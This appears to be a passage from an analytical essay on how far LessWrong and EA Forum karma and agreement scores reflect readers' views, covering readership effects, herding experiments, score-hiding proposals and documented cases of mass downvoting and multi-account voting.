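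In one of the best-known exceptions, a user wrote, when the EA Forum introduced agreement voting, that he couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with something and wanting more people to see it. Other users upvoted his comment and disagreed with it. One explained that he was doing so because the comment was a sensible argument for a position he didn't hold. Another comment on the list had about three times as many karma points as agreement points, which a reader took to mean that its opinion was controversial. The comments with the highest agreement scores mostly defended effective altruism's leaders, or something they had done, against questions and criticism.

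Readers of the comparison gave three explanations for the general pattern:

- Voters are biased, and think that comments they agree with are better contributions than they really are.
- Voters tend to agree with what is true, and true comments tend to be more useful.
- Some comments have many more readers than others, which raises both scores.

The person who proposed the first two replied that the third could be broken down into them. It can't, because differences in readership are enough to produce a correlation on their own. Imagine four comments in a thread with 100 readers and four in a thread with 1,000. In each thread, net upvotes come to either 4 or 8 percent of readers, net agreement comes to either 2 or 4 percent, and each combination occurs once:

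| Net upvotes / net agreement | 100 readers | 1,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
| 4% / 2% | 4 and 2 | 40 and 20 |
| 4% / 4% | 4 and 4 | 40 and 40 |
| 8% / 2% | 8 and 2 | 80 and 20 |
| 8% / 4% | 8 and 4 | 80 and 40 |

Within either thread, the correlation between karma and agreement scores is zero, so a comment's karma doesn't help predict how many people agreed with it. Across all eight comments, the correlation is 0.78. Combining threads like these produces a positive correlation as long as comments usually get more upvotes than downvotes and more agreement than disagreement. Weighted votes have a similar effect, since one user with a lot of karma can add several points to both scores.

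Readership was probably a large part of the explanation in 2022. A commenter noticed that most of the highest and lowest scores came from threads about the year's controversies, which huge numbers of people were reading. Voters' own accounts also support the other two explanations, since some people admit to rewarding agreement, and others upvote a comment because it makes a correct point they were about to make themselves.

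Comparing comments within one thread, especially those posted at about the same time, would remove much of the effect of readership. If the two scores still rose together, the remaining explanations would be bias and truth. Votes alone can't separate these, so somebody would have to check which comments were right.

A high score combined with a negative agreement score is unusually good evidence that readers valued a comment, because its voters can't simply have been rewarding an opinion they shared. A user on both forums asked for a way to sort comments by this combination, expecting to find arguments that had changed people's minds. When asked for an example of a comment that had helped him even though he disagreed with it, he named one by Matthew Barnett that he mildly disagreed with and one by Paul Christiano that he strongly disagreed with.

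### Two opposed posts with nearly the same score

Neither forum appears to have given posts an agreement vote. EA Forum users had wanted one so that readers could tell whether the community accepted or rejected criticism that it appreciated. Without it, a historian has to infer agreement from a post's score or look for evidence of it elsewhere.

LessWrong's two most popular posts of 2022 show how misleading it can be to infer agreement from votes. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone and that nobody had a workable plan to prevent it. Two weeks later, Christiano published "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, but disagreed on many other points, including how much researchers could learn from weaker systems before dangerous ones arrived. He also thought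 Yudkowsky was far more confident than his arguments justified. In April 2025 the posts had 929 and 898 points.

A reader could conclude from the first number alone that LessWrong's readers had embraced Yudkowsky's pessimism in the summer of 2022, or from the second alone, with almost as much support, that they had rejected his certainty. At least two explanations fit both numbers. The site may have had two large camps that each upvoted the post they agreed with, or most of the same people may have upvoted both posts because they were glad that two of the leading people in the field had written out the argument.

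Suppose two posts each got upvotes from 500 people. Those votes came from 1,000 different people if the posts drew two separate camps, but from only 500 if every voter upvoted both. If n different people upvoted at least one of the posts, then 1,000 − n upvoted both. Outsiders can't count n, but LessWrong's moderators could do so from their records without naming anyone.

Many readers probably upvoted both posts, since so many voters say they upvote arguments they disagree with. The posts also share some important premises, and a reader could consistently agree with most of both. Counting the readers who upvoted both would not show which post they found more convincing. Counting downvotes would not show this either. A reader who thought "AGI Ruin" was excellent and deserved 300 points had a reason to downvote it whenever its score was above 300, which was the case for most of its history.

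It is safer to conclude that a great many people approved of both posts and wanted them on the site. The scores differ by 31 points, which is less than four users with 10,000 karma would add with strong votes.

### Polls and surveys

The EA Forum began letting users put polls in their posts in April 2025, according to its *Polls* (2025), so authors can ask readers directly whether they agree with something. Readers answer by placing themselves along a single line with a label at each end. Tremlett (2025) explains in *Using the EA Forum's Poll Feature* that authors can use a poll for a yes-or-no question or to find out how far people agree with a statement. Polls solve two of the problems with agreement votes, because everyone answers the same question and the author has to choose one claim.

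Before that, some EA Forum users asked readers to treat agreement votes on short notes, which count as comments, as a ballot, and a few still do. The EA Forum's *Polls* page includes one such note about protests for a pause in AI development. Its author posted three comments, saying that the protests' effect on the world was positive, negligible or negative, and asked people to agree with one of them. The result would settle a bet on a prediction market. The note had 10 points, which doesn't show what anyone thought of the protests.

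Howard's poll asked whether vote power should scale with karma, and its page shows both poll answers and scores. The poll post had 48 points and 43 comments in the list for the EA Forum's *DIY Debate Week* (2025), an event that encouraged users to write such posts. Its score doesn't show which side was ahead, because people on both sides had reason to welcome the question. The scores of individual answers are not much clearer. One commenter wrote that vote power should scale with karma but less than it does now, with the strongest votes worth perhaps 4 or 5 points instead of 8. That answer had 18 points, but readers could have upvoted it either because they wanted equal votes and agreed with its criticism of the present gap, or because they supported weighting in principle.

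Polls also inflate comment counts, another number that historians use. After someone votes in a poll, the page prompts them to leave a comment. During the 2025 event, a user noticed many blank comments and guessed that people thought their vote wouldn't count without one. The event's announcement had 84 points and 6 comments, while Howard's poll had 48 points and 43 comments. Part of that difference comes from the prompt, so comment counts on poll posts are not comparable with those on ordinary posts.

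The respondents are still whoever happened to see the post and cared enough to answer, whereas a survey can reach people who never saw it. A note on the *Polls* page quotes one finding from a 2024 survey of the effective altruism community by Rethink, a research organisation. The survey asked whether the community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. Of those who were asked, 3 percent strongly agreed and 18 percent somewhat agreed, while 35 percent somewhat disagreed and 15 percent strongly disagreed. The note's author thought this was a bad result for people who claim to value intellectual humility. The note had 29 points even though its author was criticising the larger group, those who disagreed.

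The survey's respondents and the note's voters were different people, so the comparison is loose. Still, somebody who found only the note could easily have taken its score as a sign that effective altruists wanted to defer to experts more, when the survey had found that more than twice as many people held the opposite view.

For the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, the equivalent would be a survey asking alignment researchers about particular claims, such as whether experiments on weaker systems can teach people enough to control stronger ones. This would show how the field was divided far better than the two posts' karma scores of 929 and 898 do, but it would not show how LessWrong's readers were divided, since many of the people who voted were not researchers. A survey on the site itself would mostly reach regular users rather than all its readers.

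## Experiments on whether votes follow earlier signals

People who vote towards a target pull a post's score back to the level they think it deserves. Other voters may upvote a post partly because somebody else already has, which researchers call herding. Where herding is common, a post's final score depends on who happened to arrive first as well as on what readers thought.

### How a small lead grows

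Early votes can determine a post's score even if no voter copies earlier voters, because the forums sort posts partly by score. Suppose two equally good posts go up at the same time, and one in twenty readers of each post upvotes it. One post starts with 3 points and the other with 2, so the first sits higher on the page and gets 200 readers an hour while the other gets 100. After ten hours, the first has 3 + 100 = 103 points and the second has 2 + 50 = 52, so the lead has grown from 1 point to 51 even though readers liked the posts equally.

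If herding also raises the share of readers who upvote the higher-scoring post from 5 percent to 6 percent, that post finishes on 123. Readers may also open high-scoring posts just to keep up with what everyone is discussing, as *Sort forum posts by* pointed out, which would widen the gap further.

A story's position matters a great deal on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers that shows its ranking in pages of 30 stories. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, looked at stories that entered the ranking with exactly 3 upvotes and within half an hour of submission. Since their votes were equal and their ages similar, the page they started on depended mostly on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Stories that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 points, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

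### Gwern's coin flips

In February 2012, LessWrong user Grognor noticed that the first comment on the site's highest-scoring posts often began by announcing an upvote. He thought such comments led other people to upvote. Another user suggested that an appealing post would produce both the votes and the comment. In *LW anchoring experiment*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern tried to separate the two explanations by flipping a coin to decide which comment each post got.

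Whenever Gwern published a post, he flipped a coin and then commented from a second account, Rhwawn. For heads, the comment said "Upvoted" and gave a stock reason, such as "not at all obvious". For tails, it said "Downvoted", with a reason such as "not enough math". He included a reason because he expected that a comment without one would quickly attract downvotes and disappear from view, and he used stock reasons because real criticisms would have varied in quality. The account never voted on the posts, although a later description of the experiment on LessWrong says it did.

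Gwern invited eight other frequent authors to take part, and shared the account's password with those who agreed. He recorded each post's score after 30 days. He had planned to continue for a year but had lost interest by September, and the experiment ended with 17 posts:

| First comment | Scores after a month | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Upvoted" (8 posts) | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62, 120 | 44.0 | 35.5 |
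| "Downvoted" (9 posts) | 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33, 45 | 20.8 | 19 |

The post with 120 points was by Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain. Without it, the mean of the "Upvoted" group falls to 33.1 and its median to 22, only 3 points above the other group's.

Gwern used a rank test, which considers only the order of the scores, so one very high score can't dominate the result. Of the 72 possible pairs of one post from each group (8 × 9), the "Upvoted" post has the higher score in 53, counting each tie as half. If the comments made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11 percent of the time (p = 0.11). Without Alexander's post, the figures are 44 of 63 pairs and p = 0.20.

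He also tried a Poisson model, a standard way to analyse counts, and it gave a very small p-value. That result isn't credible, because the model assumes that the variance of the scores roughly equals their mean, but in the "Downvoted" group the mean is 21 and the variance is 137.

The experiment provides weak evidence that the tone of the first comment affected scores, and hardly any evidence of how much. With Alexander's score replaced by an average one, Gwern estimated the gap at 12.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from −7 to 32. That range includes both no effect and an effect larger than most of the scores. Given the spread of the other 16 scores, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 8 points about a third of the time. Gwern argued that in so small a sample, a first comment would need a grotesquely large effect to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so missing that threshold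 is only weak evidence against herding.

Every post got a planted comment, so Gwern couldn't tell whether praise had raised scores or criticism had lowered them. The "Downvoted" comments ended at about −6 on average and the "Upvoted" ones at about 0. The site hid comments with low scores, so many later readers probably never saw the criticism.

While LessWrong still had its Discussion section, a user proposed a test with real votes. A program would vote a random post or comment up or down by one point and withdraw the vote five days later. The upvoted items would end with higher scores than the downvoted ones if readers herded, and with lower scores if readers steered each item towards the score it deserved. Someone else calculated that 100 upvoted and 100 downvoted posts would give a confidence interval between 3.7 and 6.8 points wide, and that a test with 400 of each would need three or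 four months' worth of posts. The plan seems to have gone no further.

Small samples can miss small effects, as a test of online petitions shows. Researchers added signatures to some of 200 petitions and found no significant effect on later signing. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues then repeated the test with 400 petitions that were much more alike, and found that more planted signatures led to slightly more real ones.

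### Planted comments on Facebook

Donati and Song (2026) ran the nearest large equivalent to Gwern's test in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*. They showed about a million Facebook users posts from a racial justice organisation. The posts were randomly shown with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. All the comments came from real users who had seen the posts earlier.

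Supportive comments made little difference to how people responded. Compared with no comments, opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by about 43 percent and clicks on the link by 15 percent. But in a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made attitudes towards the organisation less favourable and reduced donations to it by 7 percent.

Criticism therefore brought the posts more attention and less agreement. On LessWrong, a hostile first comment might similarly start a long argument and bring in readers who side with the critic. But Facebook has no downvote, so the experiment can't show what net score such a post would get.

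### Random votes on other sites

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran the best-known experiment with votes, reported in *Social influence bias* (2013). For five months, they gave some comments on a news site a single upvote and others a single downvote as soon as they appeared. They have never named the site. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments. The next person to see a comment they had upvoted was 32 percent more likely than usual to rate it positively, and the final ratings of these comments were 25 percent higher on average.

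Downvotes had no such lasting effect, because they attracted both further downvotes and upvotes from people who wanted to correct them, and the two cancelled out. Earlier votes can therefore influence later ones a good deal in both directions even when the average effect is zero.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the extra upvote had changed people's opinions or only attracted more users who tend to upvote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, wrote that the team found little evidence that it attracted a different kind of voter. The proportion of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

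Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, did much the same on Reddit, with both posts and comments, and checked the scores four days later. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, gave random new questions one or two upvotes and followed them for four weeks. The results differ a good deal:

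| Experiment | Effect of an upvote | Effect of a downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | Final rating up 25% | No lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | Final score up 11% | Final score down 5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | No clear change in the average | Final score down 37% |
| Wachs and colleagues, questions | 0.2 more net votes, 12 more views | Not tested |

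Much of the difference probably comes from how each site arranged its pages. The unnamed news site listed comments by date, so an extra vote changed the number readers saw but not the comment's position. On Reddit an extra vote also moved a post up the page, and Glenski and Weninger attributed most of the 11 percent to this. By default Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments in a thread, so a single downvote in a busy thread could hide a comment before anyone had a chance to vote it back up.

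The percentages are also averages over very unequal scores. At least half of the Reddit posts ended with 2 points or fewer, and an 11 percent increase for those posts is a fraction of a point. The early upvote mostly helped posts that were already doing well. It made a post about 25 percent more likely to reach 2,000 points.

On Stack Overflow, the upvote also affected the person who had asked the question. Over the next four weeks, people who received one were 6 percent more likely to ask another question and 13 percent more likely to answer someone else's. A second upvote had no measurable further effect. If LessWrong authors react the same way, early votes affect which ideas they go on to develop, as well as their posts' scores.

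### The same songs in eight worlds

An experiment with one random vote doesn't show how differently the whole ranking might have turned out, because that requires letting the ranking form several times from the same start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

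Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than they did among people choosing independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs by number of downloads instead of in random order, roughly as a forum's front page ranks posts by score. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

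*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reversed the popularity ranking of songs shown to participants. Most songs' actual popularity moved towards the false ranking, but the reversal didn't last for the market as a whole.

Later researchers tried to separate the effect of a song or story's position from the effect of displaying its popularity. Hogg and Lerman found that position had about twice as much influence, according to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), a newer version of the music experiment. If the same is true of LessWrong, hiding scores while still sorting by them would remove only the smaller of the two influences.

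### Whether LessWrong's voters behave the same way

LessWrong sorts posts partly by score, so the Reddit posts resemble its posts more closely than the comments on the unnamed news site do. LessWrong's first votes can be much heavier than any vote in these experiments, because one strong vote or an author's automatic vote can add 9 points or more. Nobody has tested how readers react to a first vote that large.

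The effect of an early downvote is less clear. One LessWrong user said that a negative score made him more likely to read something, because it was unusual, and that he might then downvote it further if it was bad. A member of the site's team said that he often strongly upvotes posts and comments that have fallen below zero for no good reason, then takes the vote back once others have upvoted them. This resembles the correction that Muchnik and colleagues observed. Such correction depends on somebody noticing in time, because the site's list of all posts leaves out anything at −5 or below by default.

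Herding on the news site also varied by subject. It occurred in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the music researchers, wondered whether the site's users were simply more positive than most people. Posts about AI safety could resemble either group of subjects.

Some LessWrong users say they don't always resist herding, although they know more about psychological biases than most people do. A participant in the conversation that led to Gwern's experiment admitted that he occasionally caught himself wanting to upvote something because others had, although he usually decided how to vote before reading the comments. People may also misjudge how much others influence their votes. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users thought social influence hardly affected how they voted.

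The team member who rescues downvoted posts called the username perhaps the most important sign of a comment's quality. A well-known author's post may get many early votes because of the name, and more later because of those early votes. None of these experiments shows how much of such a post's score comes from the author's reputation, from herding and from the post itself.

### Proposals to hide scores

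*Sort forum posts by* suggested that the EA Forum hide every post's author and score for the first 24 hours, so that readers would spread more evenly over the day's posts and scores on the second day would depend less on luck and fame. The author acknowledged that this would remove information readers use to decide what is worth their time. He at first doubted that herding was a serious problem in effective altruism, but later became more worried. A commenter suggested having a program vote on random new posts to measure herding, and posted the idea in the Forum's feature-request thread. As with the similar plan on LessWrong, no results seem to exist.

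LessWrong users recently argued at greater length about the order in which the site presents information. One complained that readers see a comment's author, score and agreement score before its text, so they can't form their own opinion first. He proposed moving all three below the text, or at least hiding the scores for the first hour. He thought that a displayed agreement score of 25 probably influenced readers more than the single votes in the experiments did. He uses a browser filter to hide the numbers on his own screen.

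The team member replied that readers have to choose what to read before they have read it. He estimated that he read about a tenth of what he scrolled past, and said that the difference between a comment at 2 points and one at 35 helped him choose. He added that hiding early scores would stop him from rescuing unfairly downvoted posts. He was more open to hiding the scores of new comments under posts, where early downvotes do less harm. In reply, a user suggested that the site collapse a comment only after at least two people had downvoted it.

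LessWrong has adopted some milder measures. Users can hide authors' names until they move the pointer over them. Posts now show their score as a small number in the corner, where it used to be much more prominent. In the new front-page feed, the votes on a comment appear below the text. Recent voters therefore saw the scores in a different place, or not at all, which is another reason to be careful when comparing their votes with older ones.

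Researchers can also correct for herding after the votes are cast. Stoddard estimated how many votes each article would have received if equal numbers of people had seen it and nobody had seen its score. This method needs records of each article's votes and position every few minutes, which LessWrong and the EA Forum do not publish. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) aims to remove the effects of position and herding together.

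### Differences too small to interpret

Results from other sites suggest that a difference of less than about a quarter between two LessWrong scores means very little, because a single early upvote raised average results by 11 percent in one experiment and 25 percent in another. This threshold is rough, and no experiment gives an exact one for LessWrong. The scores of "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply differ by only 3 percent. A gap of 5 points between two ordinary posts from 2012 with around 20 points each is equally uninformative.

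Larger differences in score can also be misleading if the posts were not displayed equally prominently. The bet offer of April 2022 has 1.7 times the score of the alarm post it answered, but moderators put only the bet offer on LessWrong's front page. On Hacker News, starting on the first page instead of the second multiplied the median score by seven, so placement could easily account for the whole difference between the bet offer and the alarm post.

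The order of scores is more reliable than their size. Suppose three posts would get 10, 20 and 30 points from readers who couldn't see the scores, but sorting and herding turn these into 10, 40 and 90. The top post now has nine times the score of the bottom one instead of three times, but the ranking is the same. *Sort forum posts by* warned that a post with five times the score of another probably didn't please five times as large a share of its readers.

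The music experiment supports this, at least for the best songs. Their share of downloads varied most between worlds, whereas songs of middling quality varied most in rank. On Reddit and Hacker News, the correlation between ranking by score and ranking by Stoddard's estimate of quality ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. A historian can therefore be fairly confident that a post near the top of its year's list was among the better received, but the difference between third and eighth place, or between fortieth and seventieth, is weak evidence of a difference in reception.

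Rank is much less informative near the bottom. Stoddard's correlations leave out articles that hardly anyone voted on, and about 3,500 of the 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News during his study never entered the main ranking. He also cites Eric Gilbert, who found that people had already posted more than half of Reddit's popular images at least once, to almost no response.

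## Mass downvoting and other strategic voting

Luck and herding distort scores without anybody intending it. Some people also vote to drive an author away, to promote their employer or to help their side of an argument. Such votes are weak evidence of what readers thought of a post or comment.

### Forms of strategic voting

People often call all of these "brigading" or "manipulation", but they leave different traces in the scores:

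- Mass downvoting: one person votes down many of another user's contributions because of who wrote them.
- Extra accounts, or sockpuppets: one person votes on the same thing several times under different names.
- Brigading: friends or colleagues vote together because somebody asked them to.
- Outside visitors: a link on another site brings in people who already have an opinion.
- Routine strong votes: a user habitually gives allies strong upvotes and opponents strong downvotes.

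Lizka warns in a guide to the EA Forum's norms that moderators will almost certainly ban anyone they catch mass voting or using two accounts to vote on the same thing. The rule against mass voting covers upvotes too. A LessWrong moderator suggested that voters test themselves by asking whether they would still downvote a comment if they didn't know who wrote it. Someone who downvotes forty bad comments by one user can pass this test, but may look the same in the voting records as someone with a grudge.

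Brigading is harder to define because people share posts with colleagues all the time. *Please don't vote brigade*, a notice by one of the EA Forum's moderators, allows people to send a post to colleagues and say what they like about it. It mostly accepts adding "upvote the post if you like it", but not asking colleagues to downvote criticism of your work, even if the request is conditional. Its worst example is asking people during a call, when the person asking can easily check whether they did it. In the comments, one reader admitted to recently voting on a post more to support friends and colleagues than because of its quality. Another had seen people ask for upvotes on Slack a couple of times and thought they meant well.

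Routine strong voting breaks no firm rule. Jason, in the same comments, thought that people's voting power probably depended more on their willingness to use strong votes than on their karma. The table of weights supports him. Someone with 1,000 karma who always uses strong votes adds 6 points each time, three times as much as someone with 10,000 karma who only uses normal votes.

### The Eugine_Nier case

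The best-documented case of mass downvoting was on the first version of LessWrong. Users had been complaining of it for some time. In May 2013 one reported that somebody seemed to have downvoted every comment they had ever made, reducing their user karma from more than 1,200 to −80. Another user later recalled that people had argued about whether such attacks were imaginary.

In June 2014 a developer at Trike, the company that maintained the site's software, investigated a complaint from a user called Jiro. Kaj_Sotala (2014), in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?*, published the developer's report with the names removed. One account had downvoted over half of Jiro's comments, casting hundreds of votes. Jiro's next-largest downvoter stood at −15.

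Kaj_Sotala, a moderator, had been given no instructions except to fight spam, so he asked other users what to do. While they argued, he had the developer check the downvotes received by other users who had complained. The same account, Eugine_Nier, was by far the biggest downvoter of six more users, and an eighth target was identified during the discussion. In one case, the account had cast 26 times as many downvotes as the next-biggest downvoter.

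Eugine_Nier admitted to the mass downvoting when the moderator wrote to him. He said that the karma system was failing to keep out weak material and that he was "weeding" users who didn't show enough rationality. The moderator banned him permanently on 3 July.

The ban stopped him from posting but not from voting. Some of his targets reported new downvotes over the following days. One of them checked recent comments by the others, found at least one downvote on each, and suspected that a script was still running. The timing fits that suspicion, but nobody published records showing who cast the votes. On 24 July the moderator added that banned users could no longer vote.

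The developer also checked the votes received by four other users and found no clear pattern. For one of them, the ten largest downvote balances from individual voters were 150, 74, 55, 36, 32, 31, 28, 20, 19 and 17. The largest is only about twice the second and makes up about a third of the ten combined. The moderator thought the top voter might be a mass downvoter, or might just have seen and disliked a lot of that user's comments, and he declined to reverse anybody's votes on that evidence.

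He also found a second mass downvoter. The user who had complained in May 2013 had received a net 1,625 downvotes from someone other than Eugine_Nier. The target didn't want the downvoter banned, so the moderator issued a warning, and the downvoter apologised privately.

### Later accounts and the end of downvoting

According to the *LW Moderation* index, a user asked publicly on 7 December 2014 whether Eugine_Nier was evading his ban, and a moderator banned an account called Voiceofra on 23 December 2015. In 2016 the moderators banned The_Lion and The_Lion2. They identified both accounts, along with Voiceofra and the earlier account Azathoth123, as belonging to the same person, and said he had resumed mass downvoting under the new names.

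By then, users suspected him of inflating his own scores as well. One believed that at least twenty people had tried to vote down a recent post of his, yet it gained about 20 points. Another noticed that many of his comments had about half a dozen upvotes that seemed out of place. A third, whom he had often targeted, had never seen more than one suspicious downvote on a comment. These are users' observations, not findings, but they suggest that a historian should distrust high scores on his later accounts as much as low scores on his targets' accounts.

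The moderators couldn't see for themselves who had voted on a comment. In *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin*, a 2016 discussion about people leaving the site, one user argued that the problem was an "army of sockpuppet accounts" and that the person running them would change tactics if the site banned downvotes. Others wanted to disable downvoting anyway until the developers had something better.

Vaniver (2016) announced in *Downvotes temporarily disabled* on 1 December that LessWrong had turned off downvoting until administrators could see the votes on comments. Users already needed 10 karma to downvote, and several suggested raising the threshold to 100 or more. Vaniver replied in the comments that even with a threshold of 1,000, Eugine might still have twenty accounts that qualified. Another reader joked that many more comments would now be "100% positive". Comparisons between LessWrong's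 scores from that winter and earlier ones need to account for the absence of downvotes.

### Whether anyone reversed the votes

Eugine_Nier's targets wanted their points back. The developer had offered either to use an administrative account to upvote every comment Eugine_Nier had downvoted, or to add points to the victims' user karma, which would have left the scores of individual comments unchanged. Some users wanted the site to delete all of Eugine_Nier's votes, because a person who downvoted for political reasons might have upvoted for political reasons too.

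One target explained why adding upvotes wouldn't undo the damage. He used his percentage of upvotes to check whether he was reasoning badly, and gave an example of someone with 1,600 comments:

| | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net | Share of upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2,400 | 400 | 2,000 | 86% |
| After one downvote on every comment | 2,400 | 2,000 | 400 | 55% |
| After a compensating upvote on each | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 67% |

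The moderator called this a reasonable request and said he would ask what the developers could do. He had already said that they could reverse the votes if the targets wanted this. There seems to be no announcement that they did. When the site was discussing candidates for a new moderator, someone was still asking for a mass downvoting to be reversed, though it isn't clear who had carried out that attack.

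The safest assumption is therefore that the votes are still there. A researcher could test this, because each remedy would leave a different trace on a comment that originally had five upvotes:

| What happened after the attack | Score | Number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 |
| A compensating upvote | 5 | 7 |
| Deletion of the downvote | 5 | 5 |

If nearly all of the hundreds of comments by a known target of mass downvoting have at least one downvote, and other people's comments in the same threads mostly have none, the mass downvotes are probably still counted. A downvote on a single comment isn't enough to show this, since somebody else may have cast it.

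If they do, they change the score of any one comment very little. A target's comment that now shows 11 might otherwise show 12. The attacks matter more for comments near zero. An unanswered comment at −1 looks as if readers disliked it, but the score may come from one man who disliked its author. For comments by known targets from before 2017, a difference of a point or two is not evidence of how readers received them.

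The effect on what people wrote may have been larger. One target said he visited less and posted much less after the downvoting started, though he wasn't sure it was the only reason. Another, who had largely left for Facebook, didn't expect to come back. The moderators thought new users were especially vulnerable because they could mistake one person's votes for the community's opinion. They also said people had come to avoid subjects that tended to provoke an attack. A historian who finds few comments on one side of a political argument from these years can't assume few readers held that view.

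### Findings on the EA Forum

The EA Forum's moderators have published several findings about people voting with more than one account, apparently from about 2022 to 2024:

| Finding | Ban | Did they say they would remove the votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts voted on the same posts or comments more than 200 times, including on the user's own comments | 6 months | Yes |
| Two accounts voted on the same things 12 times in one day, including on the user's own comments | 1 month | Yes |
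| 13 double votes, most of them probably accidental, but two deliberate upvotes for the user's own contributions | 2 months | Not stated |
| A duplicate account voted on the same posts and comments; no number given | 6 months | Not stated |
| Eight accounts downvoted contributions from Nonlinear and upvoted criticism of it | Indefinite | Not stated |

The organisation Nonlinear was at the centre of a long dispute in effective altruism. At least one person voted many times over in that dispute, so its scores are an imperfect measure of opinion. This doesn't show that most of the criticism of Nonlinear, or most of the support for that criticism, was insincere.

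Moderators can't look up votes themselves. If they have reason to suspect someone, one of the Forum's engineers examines the records and usually shows the moderators anonymised data first. In two of these cases, some moderators had conflicts of interest, and those who decided the outcome didn't know the user's real identity. A moderator estimated that they look into somebody's voting history at most once or twice a month on average.

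The Forum also has automatic checks that can flag suspicious voting but can't prove abuse. A commenter on Lizka's guide had received a warning for voting unusually often on another user's comments. He thought it might be a false positive, because he had read many comments by particular users to understand their thinking and had judged each one separately. On LessWrong, a moderator banned an account without notice to stop it from casting more downvotes, and a user objected that an innocent person would have had no chance to explain.

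People have suspected brigading more often than they have published findings about it. *Ben Stewart's quick takes* records a sudden change in the voting on some EA Forum comments, which had previously been upvoted and downvoted more randomly. Stewart compared the change to what happened on posts related to eugenics the year before, and wanted later readers to know about it. His record is useful, but a change like that can have innocent causes. In a discussion of another suspected case, a user pointed out that Americans and Europeans are awake at different times and may have different views, that a post may reach new readers through a chat group where nobody mentions voting, and that people sometimes change their minds.

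LessWrong's moderators seem to have published little of this kind since 2018. Neither forum appears to have published a finding that employees of an AI company voted together, so such claims remain accusations.

A seemingly enthusiastic comment thread can be as misleading as a score, because comments can also be part of a campaign. *Concerns with Intentional Insights* documented that people working for the organisation created LessWrong accounts in March 2016 and praised posts by the man who paid them, without disclosing this.

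### How far one person can move a score

Under jimrandomh's table, a user with 10,000 karma can cast a strong vote worth 9 points, and the largest possible strong vote is 16. Suppose such users downvote a comment with five one-point upvotes, and a post with 150 upvotes averaging 1.5 points each. Leaving out the authors' own votes, the results are:

| | Comment | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 5 | 225 |
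| After a 9-point downvote | −4 | 216 |
| After a 16-point downvote instead | −11 | 209 |
| 9-point downvotes needed to reach zero or below | 1 | 25 |

A single downvote worth 9 points can make a comment look unpopular even if five of its six voters liked it. If the five upvotes are worth 1 point each, the comment ends at −4. If they are worth 2 points each, it ends at 1, so whether the score is positive or negative depends on the other voters' voting power. The same downvote lowers the post's score by only 4 percent, which few readers would notice.

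Most comments get only a few votes, so a small group can easily push their scores down, and a comment that the site has collapsed has little chance to recover. New posts also have few votes in their first hours. If ten people upvote a post at 1.5 points each, five colleagues with 1,000 karma each can raise its score from 15 to 45 with strong votes, and that early lead can then grow. The same 30 points would hardly affect the standing of a post with a score as high as that of "AGI Ruin".

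Weighted votes have also made mass downvoting more powerful. Eugine_Nier had more than 9,000 karma, according to one critic of his ban. Gwern counted only 20 comments from the site's monthly quotation threads among Eugine_Nier's 108 best-scoring ones, although people suspected him of earning his karma by copying quotations into those threads. Under the current table, someone with that much karma has a strong vote worth 8 points. Strong-downvoting 300 of somebody's comments would therefore remove 2,400 points, instead of the 300 it would have removed in 2014.

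### What an outsider can detect

You can rarely identify a strategic vote from the public numbers. In the example above, the comment ends with −4 points from six votes. It would show the same numbers if five people had given it one-point downvotes and one person had given it a one-point upvote, even though readers' opinions would be the opposite.

A very low score, like a very high one, can at least show that somebody voted strongly. A comment with −7 points from two votes must have received a strong downvote, but the score doesn't show whether the voter was acting on a grudge or thought the comment was dangerously wrong.

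The targets of mass downvoting had better evidence because they could watch it happen. One user who replied to Kaj_Sotala in 2014 described losing about ten points a day for months as somebody downvoted all his old comments, working back to the earliest. Anyone with dated copies of a user's comment pages could look for the same pattern. Without such copies, only the private voting record shows whether the downvotes came from one person or many.

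The private voting record can show that two accounts nearly always vote alike, and EA Forum moderators can check whether the accounts share an IP address. But even this evidence can't show whether six colleagues upvoted a post because they admired it or because their manager had asked them to.

### How common strategic voting is

In 2016 LessWrong's moderators wrote that, apart from spammers, they banned fewer than one account a year on average. Published cases on the EA Forum are also few, and some involved about a dozen votes. People who consider manipulation rare can also argue that weighted voting makes new accounts nearly useless for it, since a user with less than 10 karma can add or remove only one point.

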